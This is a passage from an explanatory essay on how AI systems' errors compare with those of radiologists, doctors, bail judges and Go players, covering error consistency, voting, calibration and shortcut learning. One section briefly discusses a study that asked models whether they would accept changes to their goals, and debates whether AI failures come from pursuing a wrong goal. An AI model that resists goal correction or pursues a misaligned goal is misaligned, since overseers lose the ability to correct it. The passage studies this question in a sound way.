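An interval cancer in the AI group can also have several causes. A low score may have sent the examination to one radiologist instead of two, when the second might have caught the cancer. The low score may also have reassured the radiologist who read the examination. Or the system may have marked the cancer correctly and the radiologists dismissed the mark. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need the score and marks for every cancer in the AI group. They could also run the system on the images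 from the control group, whose radiologists had not seen its output. That would produce a table like the one for Norway, with the advantage that both groups were screened in the same places and years.

The trial does show that AI and human errors overlap little enough for combining the two to help. One radiologist with AI support, or two for exams with the highest scores, found more cancers than two radiologists without it. If the system had missed exactly what the radiologists missed, it could have saved them work but could hardly have helped them find more cancers. The benefit may come partly from the system's marks, which can make a radiologist look again at a place she passed over.

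### Language models and types of clinical error

A mammogram reader answers one question about one kind of image. A doctor in an emergency department has to work out which diseases to consider, which tests to order and what to do in the meantime. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, therefore separates perceptual tasks, such as screening, from open-ended reasoning, in which a clinician turns unstructured information into a list of possible diagnoses and a plan. Language models can attempt open-ended reasoning, which can go wrong in more ways than a perceptual task.

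When a patient has sudden chest pain caused by a tear in the aorta, the main artery from the heart, an error in diagnosis or management can be either failing to do something or doing the wrong thing.

| | Omission | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Leaves the tear off the list of possibilities | Settles on a heart attack |
| Management | Suspects the tear but orders no scan | Gives a clot-dissolving drug, which could cause fatal bleeding |

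Error consistency counts a shared error whenever a language model and a doctor both fail this patient, even if they make different errors among the four. The type of error matters for safety because a checklist of dangerous causes of chest pain may catch an omission, while requiring a second person to approve certain drugs may catch a wrong action. A model that lists 15 possible diagnoses will omit fewer than a doctor who names three, so comparing them on diagnosis alone would favor the model, even though its longer list may prompt unnecessary tests.

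Doctors may lean towards omissions, since those in the warfarin study seemed to react more to harm from prescribing the drug than to harm from withholding it. A language model doesn't necessarily lean the same way, and its developers can shift its tendency through how they score its answers in training.

Management is also harder to score than diagnosis. A later scan or operation may confirm what was wrong with a patient, but not whether another treatment would have worked better. So researchers have to ask other doctors to judge the plan, and those doctors may share the habits of the doctors being compared with the model.

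A study needs many patients to count errors by type. In 2026, researchers compared OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, with doctors on 76 emergency-department patients. If a model and a doctor were each wrong on 19 of the 76 patients, and their errors were unrelated, they would share about five errors, though chance could make the number anywhere from one to nine. Dividing those five among the four cells of the table would leave about one in each. Testing a newer model that made fewer errors would require even more patients.

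## Are language models' mistakes random or systematic?

Comparing one answer from a model with one from a doctor doesn't show whether the model would make the same mistake again. A language model may give a different diagnosis when asked about the same patient a second time. A hospital could catch errors that vary this way by asking again. But if the model gives the same wrong diagnosis every time, asking again won't catch the error and will make the model look more reliable than it is.

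### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

The split of error into bias and noise that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein apply to human judgement also works for multiple-choice questions. Take a question with four options, of which A is right. Write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so that A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and B is (0, 1, 0, 0). The squared error of an answer is the sum of its squared differences from the right one, which is 0 for A and 1² + 1² = 2 for any other option. Averaged over many attempts, this error is again the sum of bias² and noise², here under its statistical name, variance. Bias² is the squared distance between the model's average answer and the right answer. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and that average. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, call the share of the error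 that comes from variance error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

| Model | A (right) | B | C | D | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Varying | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.7 |

The varying model is wrong 40% of the time, so its error is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Its average answer is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0), so its bias² is 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.24. The remaining 0.56 is variance. When each attempt picks a single option, the variance is also the probability that two attempts give different answers.

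### What voting can repair

The simplest way to use repeated attempts is to take the most common answer. The fixed model always answers B, so a vote over any number of its attempts also gives B. If ties are broken at random, the varying model's vote is right 77% of the time with five attempts and about 98% of the time with 25.

Voting can make a model less accurate even when its answers vary, because it returns the model's most common answer more reliably, which helps only when that answer is right. If a model gives the wrong answer B 60% of the time and the right answer A 40% of the time, its error-incoherence is 0.4, but a vote over 25 attempts cuts its accuracy from 40% to 15%.

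This limits a remedy that Schneier and Sanders recommend, asking a model the same question repeatedly in slightly different ways and combining the answers. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested voting over 64 attempts at hard science questions. For small models from two families, voting lowered accuracy on more than half of the questions. The overall loss may be small, because a model that rarely answers a question correctly has little accuracy to lose on it.

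Larger models can have the same problem. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) asked one of Google's Gemini models each of its questions about videos three times. Taking the majority answer scored 77.4%, about one percentage point below an ordinary single attempt. When Gemini got a question wrong, at least two of the three runs had often misread the video in the same way, such as by counting something twice because it appeared in two shots.

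### What *The Hot Mess of AI* measured

Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether more capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all of which reason at length before answering. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about the models' own behaviour, such as whether they would accept changes to their goals.

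They collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For science and general knowledge, they put ten different sets of example questions before each question and made three attempts with each set. Their variance therefore includes the effects of both the changing prompt and the model's random choice of words. Their main results use a different error formula from the squared error above, but squared error gave similar results.

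Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on every kind of task. Harder questions take more reasoning, which could explain this, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual for that question had substantially higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate. But when the researchers set the models to reason for longer, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be a sign, rather than a cause, of a model having no settled answer.

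The post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that attempts with longer reasoning may vary more because of how the questions are built, not because of the models. A short argument may support only one or two of the answer options, whereas a long one can make more of them look plausible.

The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on all groups of MMLU questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, and the rise was noisy. In an artificial task, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

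RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew in most of the paper's experiments, but that the paper's summary emphasizes the exceptions. He also objects to the word "incoherence", because a nearly perfect model can count as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. For example, a model that gives the correct answer A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time has an error of 0.02 but an error-incoherence of 0.99. A reply on behalf of the researchers conceded that the word had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for advanced AI. The paper now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

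RobertM's objection also weakens the paper's prediction that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Bias in these tests can come from a lack of ability. A model that always miscalculates a chemistry problem in the same way has no wrong goal, so the balance of bias and variance on such problems is weak evidence about goals. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the variance combines at least three kinds of failure, which have different causes and remedies.

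The evidence on combining attempts is much stronger. Hägele and colleagues made 320 attempts at each GPQA question with o4-mini and averaged the probabilities it gave to each option across groups of up to 32 attempts. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias did not change, as expected from the theory. In the example above, averaging four answers from the varying model would cut its variance from 0.56 to 0.14 and leave its bias² at 0.24. This works for questions, but an agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

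### Newer measurements of agents

Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025, so the models they tested are now old. A more recent test, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), ran AI agents repeatedly on identical tasks. In a set of 50 tasks, scores varied between runs on 18% of tasks for GPT-Sol and 46% for Sonnet, though the comparison is rough because the two had initially passed and failed different tasks. Tasks recorded as passes tended to score lower when repeated, and those recorded as failures tended to score higher, so the result of a single run is partly luck.

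A larger set of 87 tasks shows how Sonnet's successes and failures were distributed over five runs.

| Result of five runs | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Passed every time | 12 |
| Passed at least once but not every time | 12 |
| Failed every time | 63 |

Sonnet's failures were mostly repeatable. Since 19.3% of all runs passed, about nine in ten of the failed runs were on tasks that it failed every time. However, a pass-or-fail score does not show whether the five runs on a task failed in the same way. Sonnet also failed at least once on half of the tasks that it passed at least once, which is a serious weakness in a system that acts without supervision.

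*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured the consistency of 15 models on two sets of tasks. An agent that completes a task with probability *p* gets a consistency score of (2*p* − 1)² for that task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The paper combined such scores with measures of how well agents cope with small changes to a task and how well their confidence predicts success to give an overall measure of reliability. Over two years of new models, accuracy improved much more than overall reliability.

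### Does reasoning make wrong answers more alike?

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, September 2026) appears to contradict Hägele and colleagues. Althoubi used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion weights, whose reasoning can be switched on or off. The weights stay the same, so any difference comes from the reasoning. He collected eight answers to each problem in five tests and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. Switching reasoning on raised this probability in all ten comparisons, four of which appear in the table.

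| Test | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 8 billion | 38% | 51% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 32 billion | 10% | 19% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, four options) | 8 billion | 65% | 77% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge, ten options) | 32 billion | 59% | 77% |

Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the problems they still got wrong might have been unusual. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that a model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems, and the other nine showed the same increase.

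The two papers measure different things. Althoubi considers only wrong answers, while error-incoherence also depends on how often the model switches between right and wrong answers. The two measures can rise together, as in this invented example.

| Reasoning | A (right) | B | C | D | Two wrong answers match | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 33% | 0.40 |
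| On | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.60 |

With reasoning on, all the wrong answers are B, but the model alternates between B and the correct answer, A, so its total error is smaller and a larger share of it is variance. The papers also make different comparisons. Althoubi compares reasoning with no reasoning, while the main result of Hägele and colleagues compares longer reasoning with shorter. Both tested Qwen3 on GPQA, so a researcher could calculate both measures from a single set of answers and see how they are related in practice.

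Althoubi found that reasoning had little overall effect on how much voting helped, although voting should help less if wrong answers match more often. Most of voting's difficulties arise on problems that a model gets right in fewer than half of its attempts, and reasoning cut the share of these problems from 36.9% to 13.6%. On MATH-500, a vote over eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors, both for models with reasoning and for models without it. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers with stronger signs of confidence, but this was not reliably better than a plain vote in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and test.

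### Consistency and medical mistakes

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) found that more consistent models reproduced more medical mistakes. They tested ten models using a collection of mistakes that language models had made and doctors had confirmed as real errors. A hospital might reasonably prefer the more consistent of two models, but these results suggest it may not be the safer choice.

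"Consistency" here means how well a model agrees with itself when it first produces something, such as an example of a medical concept or an answer with a deliberately incomplete explanation, and then judges whether its work meets the description. The researchers compared each model's consistency with how often it repeated the confirmed mistakes, adjusting for its score on medical exam questions. A 0.1 increase in consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

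The link became much weaker when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out one test, in which a model writes a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges that explanation. They point to a similar failure in triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care, where models gave broadly sensible advice but left out warnings about when to seek help. Having the same model check its answer is of little use if it overlooks the same omission.

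The evidence is limited because only ten models differ in their overall consistency. The link was statistically significant, but not strongly (*p* = 0.036), and within any one model, mistakes were no more common on the concepts it applied more consistently. The study therefore doesn't show that making a particular model more consistent would make it more dangerous. A model could also look consistent because it tends to approve whatever it reads.

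### Are experts more consistent?

Mancoridis and Hitzig also ran 200 of their tests five times each, and on average 92.3% of the runs gave the most common result for that test. That means two runs of the same test agreed between 85% and 88% of the time. For comparison, the median radiologist in Litvinova and colleagues' study repeated 79% of the diagnoses on a second reading, and fingerprint examiners repeated about 90% of their decisions.

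These tasks are too different to rank people and AI systems by consistency, but they show that both can give different answers to the same case. The judges who did worse than a model of their own habits were also inconsistent. The test conditions also partly favour language models, since researchers can repeat a question immediately without the model remembering its first answer. A radiologist needs a long gap to forget the case, and her methods may change in the meantime.

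Researchers could make a closer comparison using error-incoherence if they knew how often the experts were wrong. Suppose that a radiologist changes 21% of her diagnoses and is wrong on 20% of readings. On a yes-or-no question, her variance is 0.21 and her squared error is 2 × 0.20 = 0.40, so her error-incoherence is 0.21 / 0.40, or about 0.53. If she still changed 21% of her diagnoses but were wrong on 40% of readings, her error-incoherence would be about 0.26.

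Some professionals who have worked with both language models and human experts believe that the models' errors are less regular. In *Characterising AI Models for Cataloguing*, Arana-Catania and Jefferies (2026) tested five models on 87 old dissertations at Oxford's Bodleian Libraries, using 12 versions of the instructions. They judged the models' errors "less consistent and logical" than those of human cataloguers, which are often systematic and so easier to find and correct. For one dissertation, GPT-4.1 gave the correct date of 1759 in two output formats but 1770 in a third. It also invented a height of 22 cm, although the images contained no ruler.

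This is a useful warning to a library that plans to check only a sample of its records. But Arana-Catania and Jefferies did not measure human errors on the same dissertations, so their comparison rests on professional judgement. Their example also changes the output format each time, so it shows that an irrelevant detail of the instructions can change a date, but not how much the answers would vary if the same request were repeated.

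### Do models show when they are likely to be wrong?

Schneier and Sanders's claim about confidence is about discrimination, which means that a model's confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A test of the claim needs to separate this from calibration. A model is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence, and likewise at other levels. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

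In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models were overconfident. On average, they reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. But answers with higher confidence were much more likely to be right.

In one set of questions, models guessed a person's age at death from the person's sex and an age already reached, and gave the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables supply the real probability, so the researchers could vary the difficulty without changing the subject. With a one-year margin, the hardest version, the models reported 34.2% confidence when the real probability was 9.6%. With wide margins, they tended to be underconfident. Models that reason before answering were much better calibrated overall, with an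 average confidence of 53.5% for guesses that had a 54.2% chance of being right. The other models averaged 66.5% confidence for guesses that had a 52.8% chance.

People show the same pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that confidence tracks accuracy imperfectly. If accuracy is 40 points lower on harder questions but confidence is only 20 points lower, overconfidence grows by 20 points, for both people and models.

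Other studies are less favourable to the models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear general difference between models' confidence in right and wrong answers. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own rather than the user's. For some wrong answers, this raised confidence from close to zero to as high as 60%. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to guess an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when they were wrong. This was only one unusual task, though, and even a careful judge might have had little evidence to go on.

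Guessing also makes such tests harder to pass. Suppose a model can reliably answer 20 of 100 questions and guesses the rest from four options. About 20 of its guesses will be right, so about half of its right answers will be lucky guesses, which no honest measure of confidence could separate from its wrong ones. Althoubi calculates that one Google model, Gemma-3-12B, was in almost exactly this position on GPQA-Diamond. Low discrimination on a very hard test can therefore occur because the model could reliably answer few of the questions or because its reported confidence was unreliable.

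Disagreement among a model's answers to the same question is often a better sign of error than its stated confidence. In the Qwen3 models Althoubi tested, agreement among eight answers ranked right answers above wrong ones more than 90% of the time on MATH-500 and between 80% and 89% of the time on the other tests. Agreement helps detect errors that vary between attempts, but it is misleading when a model repeats the same wrong answer all eight times.

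### How well does Schneier and Sanders's claim hold up?

The claim about confidence is right for some models and tasks but too strong as a general rule. Leading models can be confidently wrong, and users should not treat a stated 90% as a measured probability. But the 11 models Michael and colleagues tested were more confident when they were right. So was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Shi and colleagues' comparison, and its confidence predicted its errors better than agreement among the human raters predicted theirs. To compare models with experts such as radiologists or judges, researchers would have to ask both for their confidence on the same cases.

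The other half of the claim, that mistakes are scattered evenly over topics, fits the evidence worse. The models in Michael and colleagues' study did very well on science trivia but got only 58.6% of logic problems from a law school entrance test right, compared with their 79% average. Hägele and colleagues found that models were less accurate on questions that took more reasoning, and most of Sonnet's failures as an agent were on tasks that it never completed. Randomly scattered mistakes would not produce these differences.

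None of these results sorts mistakes finely enough to show whether they are random or systematic. A direct test would check whether a model that gets one calculus question wrong is more likely to get another wrong, and whether that tendency is as strong as in people. The questions that are hard for a model also differ from those that are hard for a person, so a model's mistakes can cluster and still surprise the person checking them. An average can hide a rare absurd answer to an easy question, like the goat-eating cabbages, and someone who checks only the hard questions would miss it.

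## Why do AI systems and experts disagree, and when is neither wrong?

When an AI system and an expert reach different decisions, often one of them has made a mistake. But both can be right if they have different goals, or if they estimate the same risk but apply different thresholds for acting on it. They may also disagree because they have different information, because they learned from different past cases, or because they rely on different cues in the same information. These disagreements usually do involve an error, though the expert may be the one who made it.

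### Different goals

In Go, a win by half a point counts as much as a win by 50. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 games between professionals with 200 from computer tournaments, whose programs ranged from amateur to superhuman strength. The study used KataGo to estimate how many points each of the first 200 moves in a game lost relative to the best available move, and counted a loss of more than three points as an error.

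| Share of moves that were errors | Programs | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| All positions | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Contested positions | 2.1% | 4.4% |

Across all positions, the programs seem to err four times as often as the professionals. One reason is that a program with a big lead plays safe moves that give up points. Suppose one move keeps a 20-point lead with a 97% chance of winning, and another keeps a 14-point lead with a 99% chance. The second move counts as a six-point error, but a player who only wants to win should choose it. The other reason is that professionals usually resign hopeless games, while many programs play on and waste stones on invasions that cannot succeed. The median final lead was 70.5 points in the programs' games and 12.4 in the professionals'.

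For the second row of the table, Cerioli and colleagues kept only the part of each game before either side's chance of winning first passed 90%. In that part, mistakes still mattered to both players, and the programs erred less than half as often as the professionals.

The reversal shows that points are a poor measure of error for a player whose goal is to win. It is weaker evidence that the programs played better, because KataGo may overrate moves by programs built like itself, and its losses to cyclic attacks show that it can misjudge a position badly. The filter also makes the programs look better. Their games were often decided soon after the opening, so many of their contested positions come from early play, when professionals rarely err either. The professionals' error rate was close to zero in the first 40 moves and approached 15% near the end. The programs' rate stayed low throughout,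 but their late contested positions come only from games that no earlier blunder had decided.

Outside games, people can disagree about what the goal is. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that judges may pursue several aims at once at sentencing, unlike at bail hearings. The algorithms often predict outcomes relevant to only some of those aims. A judge who gives a high-risk offender a short sentence may accept the prediction and still think that the crime deserves no more.

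Staff who reject a system's goal may ignore its advice, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) warns. The paper describes a trial that randomly gave some employment caseworkers a tool that recommended the job programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it. They may have had other goals for their clients, or they may have doubted the estimates.

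### Different thresholds for acting

Suppose that a doctor and an AI system both estimate a 15% risk that a patient has a serious disease. The doctor orders a scan, and the system recommends against one. If *p* is the risk, a scan is the better choice when:

*p* × harm of a missed case > (1 − *p*) × harm of a false alarm

If a missed case is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for scanning a patient is a risk of 1 / (1 + *k*). The doctor thinks a missed case is nine times as bad, so her threshold is 10%. The hospital set up the system as if a missed case were four times as bad, so the system's threshold is 20%. The table compares the two policies for 100 such patients, of whom 15 are ill, and counts harm in units of one false alarm.

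| | Doctor's weights | System's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Scan all 100 (85 false alarms) | 85 | 85 |
| Scan nobody (15 missed cases) | 15 × 9 = 135 | 15 × 4 = 60 |
| Less harmful choice | Scan | Don't scan |

Each decision is the better one given how it weighs missed cases against unnecessary scans. More training data would not resolve the disagreement, because the 15% estimate is already correct. One patient's outcome would not resolve it either, since a person with a 15% risk will sometimes turn out to be ill. Someone has to decide how many unnecessary scans are worth one earlier diagnosis, and a patient might answer differently from the hospital that pays for the scans. Developers sometimes make this decision without considering it, because a classifier with a 50% threshold treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad.

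Judges' thresholds differ a great deal. In the American city that Angelova and colleagues studied, some judges released just over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%, although the court assigned cases roughly at random within each shift. A recommendation can also move a judge's threshold. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without recommendations. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. These results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge expects from a decision. For example, a judge might expect less blame for a release that went wrong if the algorithm had recommended it.

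### Different information

Experts often know something about a case that the system does not use. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, judges receive a report with an algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation to release or detain the defendant. The scores depend on facts such as age, criminal record and current charges. The report also contains information the algorithm does not use, including where the defendant lives and any remarks by a pretrial officer.

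In one such report, the algorithm recommended release with regular in-person check-ins. The officer advised something stricter because the defendant seemed to pose a threat to others, showed signs of mental illness and was already on release for similar charges. The algorithm's score could be correct on average for people with the same record and still be too low for this person.

Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. If their extra information was useful, the people they released should have missed court or been arrested less often than the people the algorithm would have released. A simple comparison would be unfair, though, because a judge who releases fewer people can achieve a low rate of misconduct just by being strict. The outcomes of detained defendants are also missing. Angelova and colleagues dealt with both problems using 37,855 cases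 and 62 judges:

1. They took all defendants with risk scores at or below some cutoff. For each judge, they calculated the share of these defendants she released and the share of those released who committed misconduct.
2. They drew a line through the 62 results and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates the misconduct that would follow if everyone below the cutoff went free, as they would under the algorithm.
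3. They repeated this for other cutoffs to find the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.
4. They compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate.

A judge who ranked defendants as the algorithm does, but preferred a stricter threshold, would match the algorithm in the last step, so any gap comes from how well she ranks defendants. Unlike the contraction method in the New York study, this method extends a line beyond the data, but the extension was usually short because some judges released almost everyone with a low score. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumption most favourable to the judges about the remaining defendants, the main result hardly changed.

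90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct on average than the algorithm's. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, though the standard error on that estimate is 14 percentage points.

The court's overall figures show how this could happen. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct, or about 13.2 per 100 defendants. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 14.7 per 100 would have committed misconduct if the court had released everyone. The difference of about 1.5 comes from the 17 people detained, so about 9% of them would have committed misconduct, a lower rate than among those released. The margin of error on the 9% is about 12 points either way, so the detained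 may have been no safer than the others. Even so, there is little evidence that the judges detained the higher-risk defendants. Releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate among those released but slightly raise the total number of people who commit misconduct.

Different goals do not seem to explain the judges' results. If the weaker judges had cared mainly about violent crime, they should have looked better when the researchers counted only arrests for violence. But the findings were similar, both on that measure and when the researchers weighted each offence by its cost to society.

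### What set the better judges apart

Because the estimates for individual judges are noisy, Angelova and colleagues used a loose cutoff and put every judge with more than a 10% chance of outperforming the algorithm in the better group. These judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, sex, race and political party made no detectable difference, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. A judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

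The better judges seem to have made good use of facts that the algorithm left out. They did better than a model that predicted their own decisions from the algorithm's inputs, while the weaker judges did worse than such a model, as judges in New York had. When the researchers asked judges what mattered in setting money bail, the better group gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, and the weaker group gave more weight to demographic facts such as race.

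The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they became more likely to detain other defendants with low risk scores. The added detentions did not detectably reduce misconduct. The doctors who prescribed less warfarin after one patient's bleed reacted similarly.

These explanations are less certain than the main comparison, because nobody randomly assigned judges to use one kind of fact or another. But because judges differ so widely, an override alone is weak evidence that the algorithm was wrong. It is stronger evidence when the person's earlier overrides turned out well.

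### Different past cases

A system and an expert can have the same facts about a patient and interpret them differently because they learned from different patients. Suppose developers train a system at a specialist hospital where 20% of patients have some disease, and a doctor works at a local clinic where 2% do. A certain finding is ten times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. At the hospital, the odds of disease before the finding are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The finding raises them to 2.5, or a probability of 71%. At the clinic, the odds rise from about 0.02 to 0.2, or a probability of 17%.

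Both estimates are right for the patients behind them. If the clinic buys the system, however, its estimate of 71% will be wrong there. The clinic can correct for the difference in how common the disease is:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at the clinic / odds of disease at the hospital)

This changes 71% to 17%, but it works only if the disease produces the same findings in both places. The clinic may see earlier cases with fainter signs, or use different equipment. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for any such difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it is used on. Experts face it too. A specialist who moves from the hospital to the clinic may at first suspect the disease too often.

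Liu, Raji and colleagues warn that hospitals and courts often buy systems built for a different population, so they cannot rely on the vendor's accuracy figures. One of their examples is the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients in hospital. Catching 33% of cases is a poor result, since alerts for a random 18% of patients would have caught about 18%. A doctor who ignored an alert from this program, or worried about a patient it had not flagged, would often have been right. The figures alone do not show how much of the failure came from a change of population. Another sepsis warning system has worked at a second location, so performance does not always collapse when a system moves.

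### Different cues in the same information

An AI system and an expert can rely on different parts of the same picture. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but not in the setting where people use the model. For example, one network told stars from moons by their location in the picture.

The best-studied medical example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by putting a tube called a chest drain between the lung and the chest wall. According to *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025), popular collections of chest X-rays often include images taken after treatment, with the drain in place. A model can then score well by finding drains, but the patients who most need a diagnosis haven't been treated yet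 and so have no drain.

Kina and Petersen (2026) deliberately strengthened this shortcut in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. In their training images, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75% of the other patients did not. They tested the models on images in which the presence or absence of a drain suggested the right diagnosis and on images in which it suggested the wrong one. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

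| Model | Drain points to the right answer | Drain points to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| The same network, recalibrated | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.893 | 0.568 |
| MedSigLIP, recalibrated | 0.757 | 0.874 |

An AUROC of 0.226 means that, about 77% of the time, the network gave a higher score to a person with a drain and no collapsed lung than to a person with a collapsed lung and no drain. Kina and Petersen also trained a small classifier on the output of MedSigLIP, a large image model that other developers had already trained on medical pictures. They did this without changing the weights of MedSigLIP, but the classifier still learned the shortcut.

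Kina and Petersen treated the shortcut as a mistaken base rate. If half of the training patients are ill, 75% of images with a drain show a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of those without, so the drain alone multiplies the odds of one by nine. They adjusted the scores separately for images with and without a drain, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. The network's AUROC on the misleading images rose from 0.226 to 0.73, so it must have learned some signs of the disease itself, which the drain had outweighed.

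The adjustment made the network worse on images where the drain had helped. It also requires someone, or another program, to record whether each image shows a drain. After the adjustment, MedSigLIP did better on the misleading images than on the others, which suggests that the adjustment went too far. The test used only 100 images, so the figures are rough.

In ordinary training data, the effect varies from model to model. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. In their own test of MedCLIP, a model that learned from X-rays and medical reports, the gap was much smaller, at 0.840 and 0.812. However, three of the five images they inspected by eye were labeled "no drain" but showed a drain. Such errors make the two groups more alike, so the true gap could be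 larger.

Drains are one of many shortcuts that researchers have documented. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists others, including the make of an MRI scanner, a surgeon's pen marks on the skin and the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray.

Language models that accept images can find shortcuts in the wording of a question. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) describes a test with 175 medical questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. Most models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing when the images were removed, but GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often refused to answer.

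*MIRAGE* (2026) reports a stronger result for more recent models. For every combination of model and test, accuracy without images was higher than the extra accuracy that images added. A model that scored 50% without images and 80% with them would fit this result, so images may still have been useful. But a small model trained only on the text of questions and answers also beat radiologists on a test about chest X-rays. If that model disagrees with a radiologist, the radiologist has used the X-ray, while the model has used patterns in how people write exam questions, which will not help with a real patient.

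An AI system might detect an unfamiliar but real sign of disease that radiologists have overlooked, in which case the error would be the radiologists'. The cue is useful if it still predicts the disease in the patients for whom the hospital will use the system. Experts can also rely on poor cues. The weaker bail judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which did not strongly predict misconduct, and too little to the aggravating factors in the officer's notes, which were more informative.

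### Questions for telling the cases apart

An analyst can ask the following questions, in order, to find out what kind of disagreement she has. She can use the first two to identify differences in values and the rest to look for errors. She should use a group of similar cases where possible, because a single outcome may be luck.

1. Did the expert and the system have the same goal? If not, judge each decision by the goal behind it. If both decisions serve their own goals well, this is a difference of values, and whoever is responsible for the service has to choose between the goals.
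2. Did they estimate the same risk? Ask the expert for a probability. If she can't give one, compare her record with the system's at the same rate of acting, as Angelova and colleagues did with release rates. If the estimates match, the thresholds differ, and this too is a difference of values.
3. Did one of them use information that the other lacked? Check whether that information predicted outcomes in earlier cases. If the expert used a fact that did, the system's estimate was wrong for this case, and its developers may be able to add the missing fact. If the fact predicted nothing, the expert was wrong to rely on it.
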